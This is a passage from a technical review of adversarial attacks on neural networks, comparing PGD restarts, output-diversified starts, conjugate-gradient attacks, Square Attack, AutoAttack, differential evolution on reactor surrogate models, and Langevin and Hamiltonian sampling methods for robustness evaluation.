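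That is reasonable evidence, but it depends on how the starting points were distributed. If PGD reaches an outlier from only one uniform start in a million, 100,000 runs would probably not find it, but PGD might reach it easily from a different kind of start.

A standard PGD test can be badly wrong, as it was for a defence called logit pairing. Logits are the scores a classifier converts to probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. One version, used together with adversarial training, paired each image with its adversarial counterpart, and another paired only unaltered images. The first raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%, and the second was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

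Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these defences in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They found that pairing unaltered images and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, both made the loss surface harder for gradient attacks to search without making the network robust. Networks that combined pairing with adversarial training were not drastically better than those that used adversarial training alone. PGD with its default settings had missed many adversarial examples, so Mosbach and colleagues recommended trying a full grid of PGD settings and many random restarts.

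The two parts of this advice address different problems. If the loss surface is bumpy, very small steps can leave the attack on the nearest bump, and restarting from other points may help. Large steps can jump over areas of high loss, and restarts cannot fully make up for that. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes another evaluation in which PGD defeated adversarial logit pairing simply by taking enough steps. That network's loss surface was bumpier than those of ordinary networks and had small gradients near the starting point, which the review treats as a form of gradient masking.

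More steps do not always help much. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on a reduced version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. The network had 57.4% accuracy against 20-step PGD with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Increasing the steps to 100, without restarts, lowered this only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 of the test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

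The exact effect is uncertain because it was measured on a subset of the test set. If the subset was a random sample, chance alone could move the result by about three points in either direction. The drop of 4.3 points is larger than that, so restarts probably found errors that extra steps had missed, but the effect on the whole test set could have been noticeably smaller.

A few restarts would probably not have revealed these errors. Carmon and colleagues attacked the same network with 40 steps and five restarts and measured 57.7%, slightly above the original figure. One would expect this if the additional errors came from inputs with a small $p$. An input with $p = 0.002$ has only a 1% chance of at least one error in five runs, but an 86% chance in 1,000.

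Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of restarts on their own network, trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. At the same $\varepsilon$ and with 40 steps per run, accuracy was 62.7% after two restarts, 62.5% after four and 62.3% after twenty. The step size and number of steps mattered more. With five restarts, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 63.4% depending on these settings. They warned that many more steps or restarts might reduce accuracy further, as they had for Hendrycks and colleagues.

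Unequal numbers of restarts can also distort a comparison between defences. In the tests by Carmon and colleagues, the pre-trained network scored 57.4%, ahead of a defence called TRADES at 55.4%. The pre-trained network's score with 1,000 restarts would put it behind TRADES, but TRADES had faced only five restarts. A fair comparison would test both networks with the same attack on the same images.

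A more recent study, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025), did use the same number of random starts for both designs it compared. These were ordinary image transformers and a variant that subtracts one attention map from another. (An attention map sets how strongly each part of the image influences the others.) The original attack success rates were averages over several PGD runs. When every input got three random starts, success rates rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO, another collection of photographs, but the variant was still generally more vulnerable.

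Some of that rise is automatic, because an average over runs estimates $p$, while the best of three gives $1-(1-p)^3$. An input with $p = 0.5$ therefore contributes 87.5% instead of 50%. Three starts are enough to check that a result does not depend on one unlucky run, but too few to find the rare failures that 1,000 restarts seem to have found in Hendrycks and colleagues' network.

### Starting points with different outputs

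Random restarts help because they let an attack follow different paths, but drawing the starting points uniformly may be a poor way to get that variety. Uniform random noise barely changes the margin between the correct class's score and that of the highest-scoring other class, which is why it seldom causes errors. The starting images therefore differ in thousands of pixel values but get almost the same scores.

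Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore moved the random draw from the input to the output. For each restart they draw a list $w$ with one number per class, uniformly between $-1$ and 1. They then change the image so that the weighted sum of its scores, $w^\top f(x)$, rises:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x (w^\top f(x^t)))\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. With three classes (cat, dog and ship), the draw $(-0.9, 0.8, -0.1)$ pushes a picture of a cat away from "cat" and towards "dog", while $(-0.3, -0.6, 0.9)$ pushes it towards "ship". Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) takes two such steps before the ordinary attack begins.

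On a robust CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry's group, the average distance between the scores of two starting points was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniform draws. Two ordinary PGD steps from the uniform starts increased their distance only to 0.43, so ODI's variety came from its randomly chosen output directions, not the additional gradient steps.

Tashiro and colleagues compared random starts with ODI using equal computation, giving PGD two fewer steps in each run that began with ODI. After 20 restarts, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 46.06% with random starts and 44.45% with ODI. For a robust ImageNet network, the figures were 43.5% and 42.3%. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 points, with accuracies of 90.31% and 90.21%. They suspect that ODI helps less on MNIST because that network is less non-linear, so random changes to the input already produce fairly varied outputs.

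ODI also improved an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that causes an error. With ten restarts, the average distance fell from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet and from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, a carefully tuned PGD attack with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 44.51%, using 180,000 gradient computations per image. ODI followed by PGD reduced it to 44.45% with 400 computations per image. Uniform starts evidently led most runs to similar results, which is a reason to be cautious about the closely grouped losses that Mądry and colleagues observed.

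Aiming different restarts at different wrong classes can also add variety. The MultiTargeted attack does this, and it lowered the same network's accuracy to 44.03% with 180,000 gradient computations, as many as the tuned PGD attack used. A tuned version of ODI lowered it to 44.00% with only 3,000. On MNIST, however, MultiTargeted did slightly worse than tuned PGD, leaving accuracy at 88.36% rather than 88.21%.

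These experiments show that the distribution of starting points matters, but not that the starts have to be random, because an attacker could also use a fixed list of output directions. A stronger test is to check whether an attack with no random draws can do as well.

### A deterministic search with more variety

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues ran that kind of test on a large scale in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). They started from Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. Auto-PGD begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when too few recent steps have increased the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. It also adds momentum by repeating part of the previous move.

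The new attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), keeps the step-size rule and changes the direction. It adds a multiple of its previous direction $s^{t-1}$ to the current gradient $g^t$:

$$s^t = g^t + \beta^t s^{t-1}, \qquad \beta^t = -\frac{g^t \cdot (g^{t-1} - g^t)}{s^{t-1} \cdot (g^{t-1} - g^t)}$$

The attack then moves each input by the step size in the direction of the sign of $s^t$ and projects the result back into the perturbation set. The formula for $\beta^t$ makes the new direction perpendicular to the latest change in the gradient.

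Suppose the loss surface is a narrow ridge that rises gently along its length. The attack starts on one side, where the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, and steps across the top to the other side, where the gradient is $(-0.5, 0.1)$. PGD would step back across the ridge. For ACG, the change in gradient is $(1.5, 0)$ and $\beta$ is $0.75/1.5 = 0.5$. The new direction is $(-0.5, 0.1) + 0.5 \times (1, 0.1) = (0, 0.15)$, which runs along the ridge.

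Yamamura and colleagues tested both attacks on 64 published robust models, 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and 5 for ImageNet. Both attacks used the negative margin as their loss, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The first run of each attack started at the centre of the perturbation set, so it involved no random draws. Any further runs started at random points.

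ACG found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD on 63 of the 64 models when each attack had one run of 100 steps. One run of ACG also matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on 49 of the models, with a fifth of the steps. Both attacks needed about the same amount of computation per step. On one CIFAR-10 model, a single ACG run took just under 7 minutes and five Auto-PGD runs took 22.

Comparing attacks with the same total number of steps separates the effect of randomness from that of additional computation. Yamamura and colleagues gave ACG 500 steps per image, either as five runs of 100, four of them with random starts, or as one deterministic run of 500. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy for five of the models, each named after the researchers who trained it. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

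| Model and data | Auto-PGD, 1 × 100 | ACG, 1 × 100 | Auto-PGD, 5 × 100 | ACG, 5 × 100 | ACG, 1 × 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 60.62% | 60.32% | 60.41% | 59.97% | 60.02% |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-10 | 56.47% | 56.03% | 56.18% | 55.64% | 55.63% |
| Ding, CIFAR-10 | 51.27% | 46.60% | 50.33% | 44.23% | 44.68% |
| Addepalli, CIFAR-100 | 31.47% | 31.88% | 31.26% | 31.48% | 31.41% |
| Salman, ImageNet | 37.28% | 36.94% | 37.14% | 36.30% | 36.46% |

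The deterministic run of 500 steps beat five runs of Auto-PGD on all 64 models except Addepalli's. It also came within 0.2 points of ACG with random restarts on all but two models. ACG with restarts did slightly better on 39 models, the deterministic run did slightly better on 23, and they tied on two. Each won equally often on CIFAR-10, but ACG with restarts did better on most CIFAR-100 models and on all five ImageNet models. Random starts may therefore still help, though usually very little.

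Restarts of basic PGD were also inefficient against Carmon's model. Twenty restarts of 40 steps each left the model's accuracy at 62.3%, while a single deterministic 100-step run of Auto-PGD lowered it to 60.62% with an eighth as many gradient computations. The lower accuracy comes from Auto-PGD's loss and the way it sets its steps, since the run involved no random choices.

With five runs each, ACG's median advantage over Auto-PGD was small, at just under half a percentage point, and the 6.1-point gap on Ding's model was far from typical. But running Auto-PGD five times instead of once gave a median gain of only about 0.2 points, so changing the search direction usually helped more than adding four random restarts.

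### Whether variety explains the advantage

Yamamura and colleagues attribute ACG's success to a more varied search. The negative margin always pushes the search towards the wrong class with the highest score at the current point. On the CIFAR-10 models, that class changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of images under ACG, but for only 1.36% under Auto-PGD. For 96% of the images that ACG broke and Auto-PGD did not, ACG was targeting a different class at the end. Auto-PGD seems to have searched mostly towards its first target class, as an attack with a poor fixed start might do.

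They also found that Auto-PGD often stepped past the edge of the perturbation set, and the projection then returned it almost to where it had been. ACG moved further per step. An attack can take long steps but still lack variety if it jumps back and forth between the same two places, so they devised a measure of how much the search points cluster.

This Diversity Index uses the last ten points of the search. For a distance $\theta$, it connects every pair of points no more than $\theta$ apart and computes a clustering coefficient $C(\theta)$, which is high when the neighbours of a point are also connected to each other. The index is the average of $1 - C(\theta)$ over all distances up to the size $M$ of the perturbation set:

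$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M \left(1 - C(\theta)\right) d\theta$$

ACG had a higher diversity index than Auto-PGD on the models where their attack success differed most. A better search direction could have both raised the index and strengthened the attack, so greater diversity may not be what made the attack stronger.

In attacks on Ding's model, Yamamura and colleagues switched between ACG's search direction and the ordinary gradient partway through, at a chosen step size. Starting with ACG's direction gave success rates of 55.8%, the same as using ACG throughout. Starting with the ordinary gradient gave at most 50.9%, close to Auto-PGD's 49.7%. These rates count all test images, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. The early part of the search, when the steps are large and the Diversity Index is highest, therefore accounts for nearly all of ACG's gain on this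 model.

They also tried forcing $\beta$ to be at least zero, as is common in other uses of the conjugate gradient method, and the search became less varied. In five runs on each of three models, the altered attack did slightly worse than Auto-PGD on two models and one point better on the third, Ding's. So the conjugate gradient formula is not enough to improve the attack, which must also be able to combine its directions using negative values of $\beta$.

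Auto-PGD outperformed ACG only on Addepalli's model, which partly fits this account. On that model, ACG searched less widely than it did on others, and Auto-PGD searched more widely. Yamamura and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that the model required a more concentrated search. When they repeated all the tests using Croce and Hein's rescaled loss rather than the margin, ACG outperformed Auto-PGD on this model too, so the exception may have had more to do with the loss.

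The experiments suggest that repeated attempts work because of their variety rather than their randomness. ODI draws random numbers but gets much more from them by spreading out the classifier's scores, and ACG gets most of the benefit of restarts without drawing any random numbers. But the evidence for ACG covers models published between 2019 and 2021, and the most direct test of its mechanism used only one of them.

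The advantage also shrinks when an evaluation already combines different attacks. Yamamura and colleagues replaced one of the Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, with ACG. The success rate rose by 0.32 points on one ImageNet model and changed by no more than 0.04 points on the other seven models.

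## Random proposals and random steps during the search

A restart changes only where a gradient attack begins, but an attack can also use random draws throughout the search, either to propose changes to the input or to perturb the gradient steps. Proposing changes at random requires no gradients.

### Random search

Random search alters its current change at random and keeps the alteration only if the margin falls. The linear classifier with three inputs shows how this differs from plain sampling. Suppose the attack must move each input by exactly 0.15, up or down. Only one of the eight possible changes causes an error, so a single random draw finds it one time in eight. Random search might start with all three inputs raised, where the margin is 0.625. Lowering the first input reduces the margin to 0.025, so the attack keeps that alteration. Lowering the second would increase the margin to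 0.325, so the attack discards that one. Lowering the third gives −0.125, and the classifier predicts B.

Building on earlier steps saves few queries with three inputs, but the number saved grows rapidly as inputs are added. For a linear classifier with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, a random draw has less than a 1 in $10^{924}$ chance of picking the best sign for every input. An attack that flips the sign for one randomly chosen input at a time, and keeps the flips that help, finds all the best signs after about 24,000 queries on average. Attacks rarely need the best possible signs, but the comparison shows how much a search gains by keeping the changes that help.

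### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, adapted random search to images. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack runs as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. It takes the current side length from a fixed schedule and places a square of that size at a random position.
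3. For each colour channel, it draws one sign and sets the change to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ across the whole square.
4. It queries the model and keeps the new square only if the margin is lower than the best so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer is wrong or the queries run out.

The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. On ImageNet the first square covers 5% of the image, which is about 50 by 50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. With 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and then four more times, ending with squares of 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel value stays at the edge of its allowed range, so the attack always uses nearly the full $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ version can't do this, because a larger change in one place leaves less length for the others. It picks two windows,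 removes the change from one and uses the freed length in the other.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter over the image. A change has its largest possible effect on a filter's output when it covers the whole filter. A 6 by 6 square fully covers a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions, while a 3 by 12 rectangle of the same area does so in only 10. This argument covers only an upper limit on the effect in the first layer, but the experimental results are consistent with it. On a normally trained ResNet-50 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, every version that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried broke essentially all of the 1,000 test images within 10,000 queries. The version with scattered pixels and independent signs needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per channel reduced it to 73.

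The opening stripes often cause an error before any search takes place. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the median number of queries was 1, so this happened on at least half of the images. This is consistent with the geometry of random noise, which assumes that every direction is equally likely. The stripes come from a much narrower distribution, chosen because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. They also have a large Euclidean length, about 19 for an image with 150,528 values.

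### Random search against masked gradients

Square Attack compares margins and never computes a slope, so a misleading gradient can't send it the wrong way. It also takes large jumps. In the one-input example with a flat stretch around the original input, PGD starting from there never moves. A one-input version of Square Attack would test only the two ends, $-1$ and $1$, choosing between them at random. It would find the error at $1$ within five queries about 97% of the time. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes no difference either, because the order of the margins stays the same. (An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities could still get stuck, since small changes in the margin might not show.)

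Because this version tests only the ends, it would never find errors that lay between 0.5 and 0.6. The acceptance rule can also trap the search, for example when two squares would lower the margin together, although either one alone would raise it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a related random search, with independent signs and no limit on the total change, eventually reaches points where the gradient of a smooth loss is close to zero. But the flat stretch in the example already has a zero gradient, and the classifier makes no error there. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the attack works against gradient masking, so the evidence that it does must come from tests like those below. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. "Clean logit pairing" is the version that pairs unaltered images.

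| Network | Limit | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained under $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 runs) | 2.4% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 runs) | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 runs) | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% (100 runs) | 0.2% |
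| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% (100 runs) | 7.2% |

One run of Square Attack (10,000 queries in the first row, 20,000 in the others) left a lower accuracy than one run of PGD on every network. The difference was large on all but the CIFAR-10 network with clean logit pairing, which already misclassified nearly every image after one run of PGD. Restarting PGD closed the gap on the logit-pairing defences and left a lower accuracy than Square Attack on three of the four, but took much more computation. On the first network, even 100 restarts left a much higher accuracy than Square Attack did.

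SignHunter, another black-box attack, also avoids gradients, but it left the first network with 94.9% accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that it searches only the corners of a small $\ell_\infty$ cube inside the allowed $\ell_2$ ball, so it misses most of the permitted perturbations.

Random search needs more effort when the gradients are useful. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%. But this took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image.

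### How AutoAttack combines the two approaches

AutoAttack uses random search as a check on its gradient attacks. Croce and Hein chose four components with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, without restarts.
- Auto-PGD with their rescaled loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
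- One run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, so the combined result depends on how much their successes overlap. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right and two attacks break 40 each. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If both break the same 40 images, combining them changes nothing, but if only 25 images are common to both, together they break 55 and the robust accuracy falls to 45%. An attack with a mediocre average can therefore be useful if it succeeds where the others fail.

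Square Attack is the AutoAttack component most likely to succeed when gradients are poor. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it beat AutoAttack's white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's tests. Still, its limit of 5,000 queries is small compared with the million above. If a defence defeats the gradient attacks and also slows random search, AutoAttack can overestimate the defence's robustness.

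### Differential evolution on reactor models

Square Attack improves one candidate at a time, while differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and uses the differences between them to propose new ones. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) used differential evolution to attack neural networks that replace slow simulations of a type of heat exchanger studied for advanced nuclear reactors.

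These networks have 102 inputs, which are the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. They predict the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 places. Because these outputs are quantities rather than classes, Roy and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted fields by more than 30%, measured as the Euclidean length of the change divided by the length of the original prediction. The attack could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs with any values within one standard deviation of their training averages.

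To change $k$ inputs, each candidate lists $k$ positions and $k$ new values, making $2k$ numbers. The population holds 20 candidates for each of these numbers, so an attack on three inputs starts with 120. In every generation, the attack builds a challenger to each candidate from the best candidate so far and two others drawn at random:

$$g' = g_{\text{best}} + F\,(g_{r_1} - g_{r_2})$$

$F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The attack rounds the positions to whole numbers, moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, and queries the model. The challenger replaces the candidate if it changes the prediction more.

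Suppose the best candidate for one input is position 40 with value 0.8, and the other two are $(62.4, 0.5)$ and $(58, -0.3)$. With $F = 0.5$, the challenger is $(42.2, 1.2)$, which becomes position 42 with value 1. The steps are large early on, when the candidates differ widely, and shrink as the population settles on a promising region, so the attack needs no fixed schedule for step size. It runs for at most 150 generations and then fine-tunes the values.

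The table shows success rates with three changed inputs. The first two columns cover 310 test cases. The last two come from a separate comparison with PGD, which is why the figures for differential evolution differ.

| Model | Random changes | Differential evolution | PGD | Differential evolution, same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.3% | 13.1% | 10% | 16% |
| NOMAD | 0.0% | 22.6% | 30% | 22% |
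| POD-DeepONet | 1.9% | 25.2% | 0% | 34% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.0% | 94.5% | 6% | 94% |

The two methods' results on S-DeepONet differ greatly, but random sampling had only 50 draws per case, while differential evolution could query the model about 18,000 times. If every draw had the same chance of success in every case, a 1.0% success rate after 50 draws would imply a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per draw, and 18,000 random draws would succeed on about 97% of cases.

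The cases surely differ, so the real figure could be much lower. By the same calculation, random draws on NOMAD with ten changed inputs would eventually succeed on every case, yet differential evolution succeeded on only 62.3%. Roy and colleagues take the near-zero random rates to confirm that the attack exploits the models' structure. It probably does, but random sampling with an equal budget would be a much better test.

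PGD gives a stronger comparison, although it also had less computing time. It did far worse than differential evolution on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, which Roy and colleagues attribute to poor gradients. On NOMAD, where they consider the gradients well behaved, PGD did better in three of the four settings. With ten changed inputs, its success rate was 82%, against 66% for differential evolution. Luck explains little of these results, since the success rate of differential evolution had a standard deviation of at most 2.8 percentage points over five seeds.

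A fixed search might do as well in some of these settings. To change one input, an attacker could try 21 values at each of the 102 positions, which takes 2,142 queries. Differential evolution can use about 6,000. For three inputs, a full grid would be far too large, but the attacker could first rank the inputs by how strongly the output responds to each. On S-DeepONet, this ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the wall positions that differential evolution chose. Trying every combination of 21 values for the top three inputs would take 9,261 queries. Roy and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unknown whether the top three would be enough.

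A large change in the prediction may also be correct. If the fluid really did enter faster, the flow should change, but the attack compares the new prediction only with the old one. The results matter most when a corrupted sensor gives the model a false reading while the plant stays the same.

Population-based searches can also be slow. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of an image with thin rectangles at random positions and angles. It first adds rectangles one at a time, each the best of 25 random candidates. It then redraws existing rectangles and keeps the replacements that lower the model's confidence. On a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 98.4% of images and took 0.22 seconds per image, while an evolutionary attack called IMPACT succeeded on 95.8% and took 22.53 seconds. However, STROKE's 2% area setting applies to the batch average, so individual images can exceed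 it. When both attacks had to produce a chosen wrong class on the same network, IMPACT succeeded more often.

### Noise added to gradient steps

An attack can also follow the gradient and add noise at every step. The usual aim is to draw many adversarial examples from a probability distribution, but the noise can also help the search escape a poor local maximum.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, build this distribution by multiplying two others. The "victim distribution" gives more weight to images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class, and the "distance distribution" gives more weight to images close to the original. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, extend the method to errors of any class. They give each candidate image $x'$ an energy:

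$$E(x') = c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2 - c_2\,L(f(x'), y)$$

The probability of drawing $x'$ is proportional to $e^{-E(x')}$, so images with a high loss and a small change are the most likely. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative weight of loss and change.

To draw from this distribution, they use Langevin dynamics, which alternates between random noise and steps that lower the energy:

$$u = \Pi(x^t + \sigma z^t), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(u - \eta\,\mathrm{clip}(\nabla E(u), -\rho, \rho)\big)$$

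Here $z^t$ is a list of fresh draws from a standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, $\eta$ is the step size, and clipping keeps each entry of the gradient between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The attack returns the image reached after a fixed number of steps.

In this attack, the only constraint $\Pi$ enforces is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The energy penalises large changes but doesn't forbid them, so an output may lie outside any fixed $\varepsilon$. The classifier may also still label the output correctly. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik show both failures and successes in their MNIST samples.

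### One worst example or many samples

A flat boundary shows how sampling differs from searching for the worst case. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, and the loss rises towards it with constant slope $s$. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the distribution above is normal, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2c_1}$ in every direction and its mean shifted towards the boundary by $c_2 s/(2c_1)$. With $c_1 = 50$ and $c_2 s = 120$, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the shift is 1.2.

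About 98% of the samples then cross the boundary, whereas unshifted noise of the same size would almost never do so. But random noise in the other 3,071 directions brings each sample's typical length to about 5.7, while the smallest successful change is barely longer than 1. An attacker who wants the smallest change, or the highest loss within a strict limit, should therefore optimise rather than sample. The noise makes the samples vary, but in this case we learn nothing new from their differences, because the successful samples all cross the same boundary for the same reason.

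### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Plain noise explores slowly because successive random moves tend to cancel out. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the search momentum. One can picture a puck sliding without friction over a hilly surface, where the height is the energy. A random push sets it moving, and its speed can carry it over a small hill. After a fixed number of steps, the method compares the total energy (height plus kinetic energy) with its value at the start and accepts the new position with probability

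$$\min\left(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

If the algorithm rejects the move, the puck stays where it was and gets a new push. This accept-or-reject rule corrects the errors from simulating smooth motion in separate steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) based an attack on this idea in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*. They describe PGD with random restarts as a set of parallel, independent chains, and argue that one long chain can better show where the adversarial examples lie. Their attack returns the sequence of images it reaches.

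Unlike the standard method, the published algorithm sets the momentum to zero before each trajectory instead of drawing it at random, so the trajectory from any given image is always the same. The algorithm makes a random draw only to decide whether to accept the result, and after a rejection it computes the same trajectory again. It climbs the loss with adaptive step sizes and projects each point back into the perturbation set. In practice, it seems closer to a deterministic attack with momentum that saves its intermediate results than to a method that samples from a known distribution.

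### Whether a finite chain covers the distribution

Wang and colleagues claim that the examples and their frequencies come to represent the "true underlying distribution" as the number of samples grows. This can be true for a correctly built chain, but it may take a very large number of samples.

Suppose a chain has only three possible images, arranged in a row. The two outer images have energy 0 and the middle one has energy 10, so the stated distribution gives each outer image a probability of almost exactly one half. At each step the chain proposes a move to the left or right with equal probability, and it accepts a rise in energy of 10 with probability $e^{-10}$. It therefore leaves an outer image about once every 44,000 steps on average. A chain of 1,000 steps that starts at the left image has a 98% chance of never leaving it, in which case its results would contain no evidence of the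 right image.

The chain's output doesn't show that it has missed a region, because its frequencies still look stable. Starting several chains at distant points can reveal the problem if they settle in different places. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, since they may all have missed the same region.

The Langevin attack has further sources of error. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir rely on a result that Langevin dynamics converges to the stated distribution, but their attack takes a limited number of fixed-size steps, clips the gradient and has no accept-or-reject rule. Even an endless run would sample from a somewhat different distribution. A short run also depends on its starting image, which is uniform random noise. For CIFAR-10, the starting image is typically at a Euclidean distance of at least 16 from the original, and apart from the added noise, each step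 can change a pixel value by at most $\eta\rho$. The attack can still find adversarial examples, but the frequencies of its samples are not reliable estimates of the probabilities given by the stated formula.

### Comparisons with PGD

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that their attack succeeded much more often than other iterative attacks against black-box models, with fewer iterations. Against white-box models, the success rates were similar. This suggests that the attack's examples transfer better to other networks, but not that it finds errors PGD would miss with full access to the model.

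They also generated 500 adversarial examples of one image and compared them with the results of PGD from 500 random starts. Their examples appeared more varied in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. This is weak evidence, since it covers a single image and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between separate groups.

The 2026 paper compares networks trained on the two kinds of adversarial example and doesn't measure which attack finds more errors. It also tests a weighting that reduces the influence of high-loss examples during training. The table shows the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the estimated probability that the answer stays correct under random noise at the largest of four scales.

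| Training examples | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| PGD with weighting | 22.74% | 62.21% |
| Langevin | 16.92% | 63.98% |
| Langevin with weighting | 17.26% | 67.12% |

Training on Langevin samples improved resistance to noise but reduced resistance to PGD. The samples seem to be the cause of the lower accuracy under PGD, since the table shows that it is about as low without the weighting. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir instead attribute it to the weighting, which gives less weight to extreme examples. The samples may be less severe than PGD's examples, or their changes may differ in size and shape because the Langevin attack has no fixed limit. Only a comparison of both attacks on the same network with the same $\varepsilon$ could distinguish between these explanations.

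### What variety adds to an assessment

Once an attack has found one adversarial example for an input, the input counts as broken, and finding more doesn't change the robust accuracy. But a developer who repairs a model or adds a detector can use the extra examples to check whether the change works on errors unlike the one that prompted it. Examples with several wrong classes, or with changes in different parts of the image, are also more useful for working out what is wrong with the classifier than repeated versions of one error.

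The type of variety therefore matters more than the number of examples. Wang and colleagues report that all 500 of their examples belonged to a single category, so different images apparently produced the same mistake. Output-diversified starts, in contrast, deliberately push the search towards different classes.

Successive images in a chain also tend to be alike. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation fades at a constant rate along the chain, 500 samples estimate an average about as precisely as 2.5 independent ones would. A report that lists 500 adversarial examples should therefore state how many separate chains they came from and how many wrong classes they reached.

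## Estimating the range of predictions

An attack on a classifier can stop at the first wrong answer, but it is sometimes more useful to know how far a prediction can move, whether or not it crosses a decision boundary. The reactor networks that Roy and colleagues attacked, for example, predict pressures and velocities, so an engineer might want to know the highest and lowest pressures they could predict while every sensor reading stays within its tolerance.

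Let $g$ be the output of interest, which may be a class score, a probability or the margin. Its range over the perturbation set $S$ is the interval

$$\left[\min_{\delta \in S} g(x+\delta),\; \max_{\delta \in S} g(x+\delta)\right]$$

In the three-input linear example with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the margin starts at 0.4 and can move by 0.525 either way, so its range is $-0.125$ to $0.925$. The probability of class A therefore ranges from 47% to 72%.

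An adversarial example exists exactly when the lower end of the margin's range is below zero. The ranges of separate class scores are less informative, because two scores may reach their extremes at different inputs. If the score for "cat" ranges from 2 to 6 and the score for "dog" from 1 to 3, the ranges overlap, but "cat" may still score higher on every allowed input.

### Inner and outer estimates

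Random draws and attacks find only values that the model actually produces. The lowest and highest of these values therefore give an inner estimate of the true range, which can be too narrow but never too wide.

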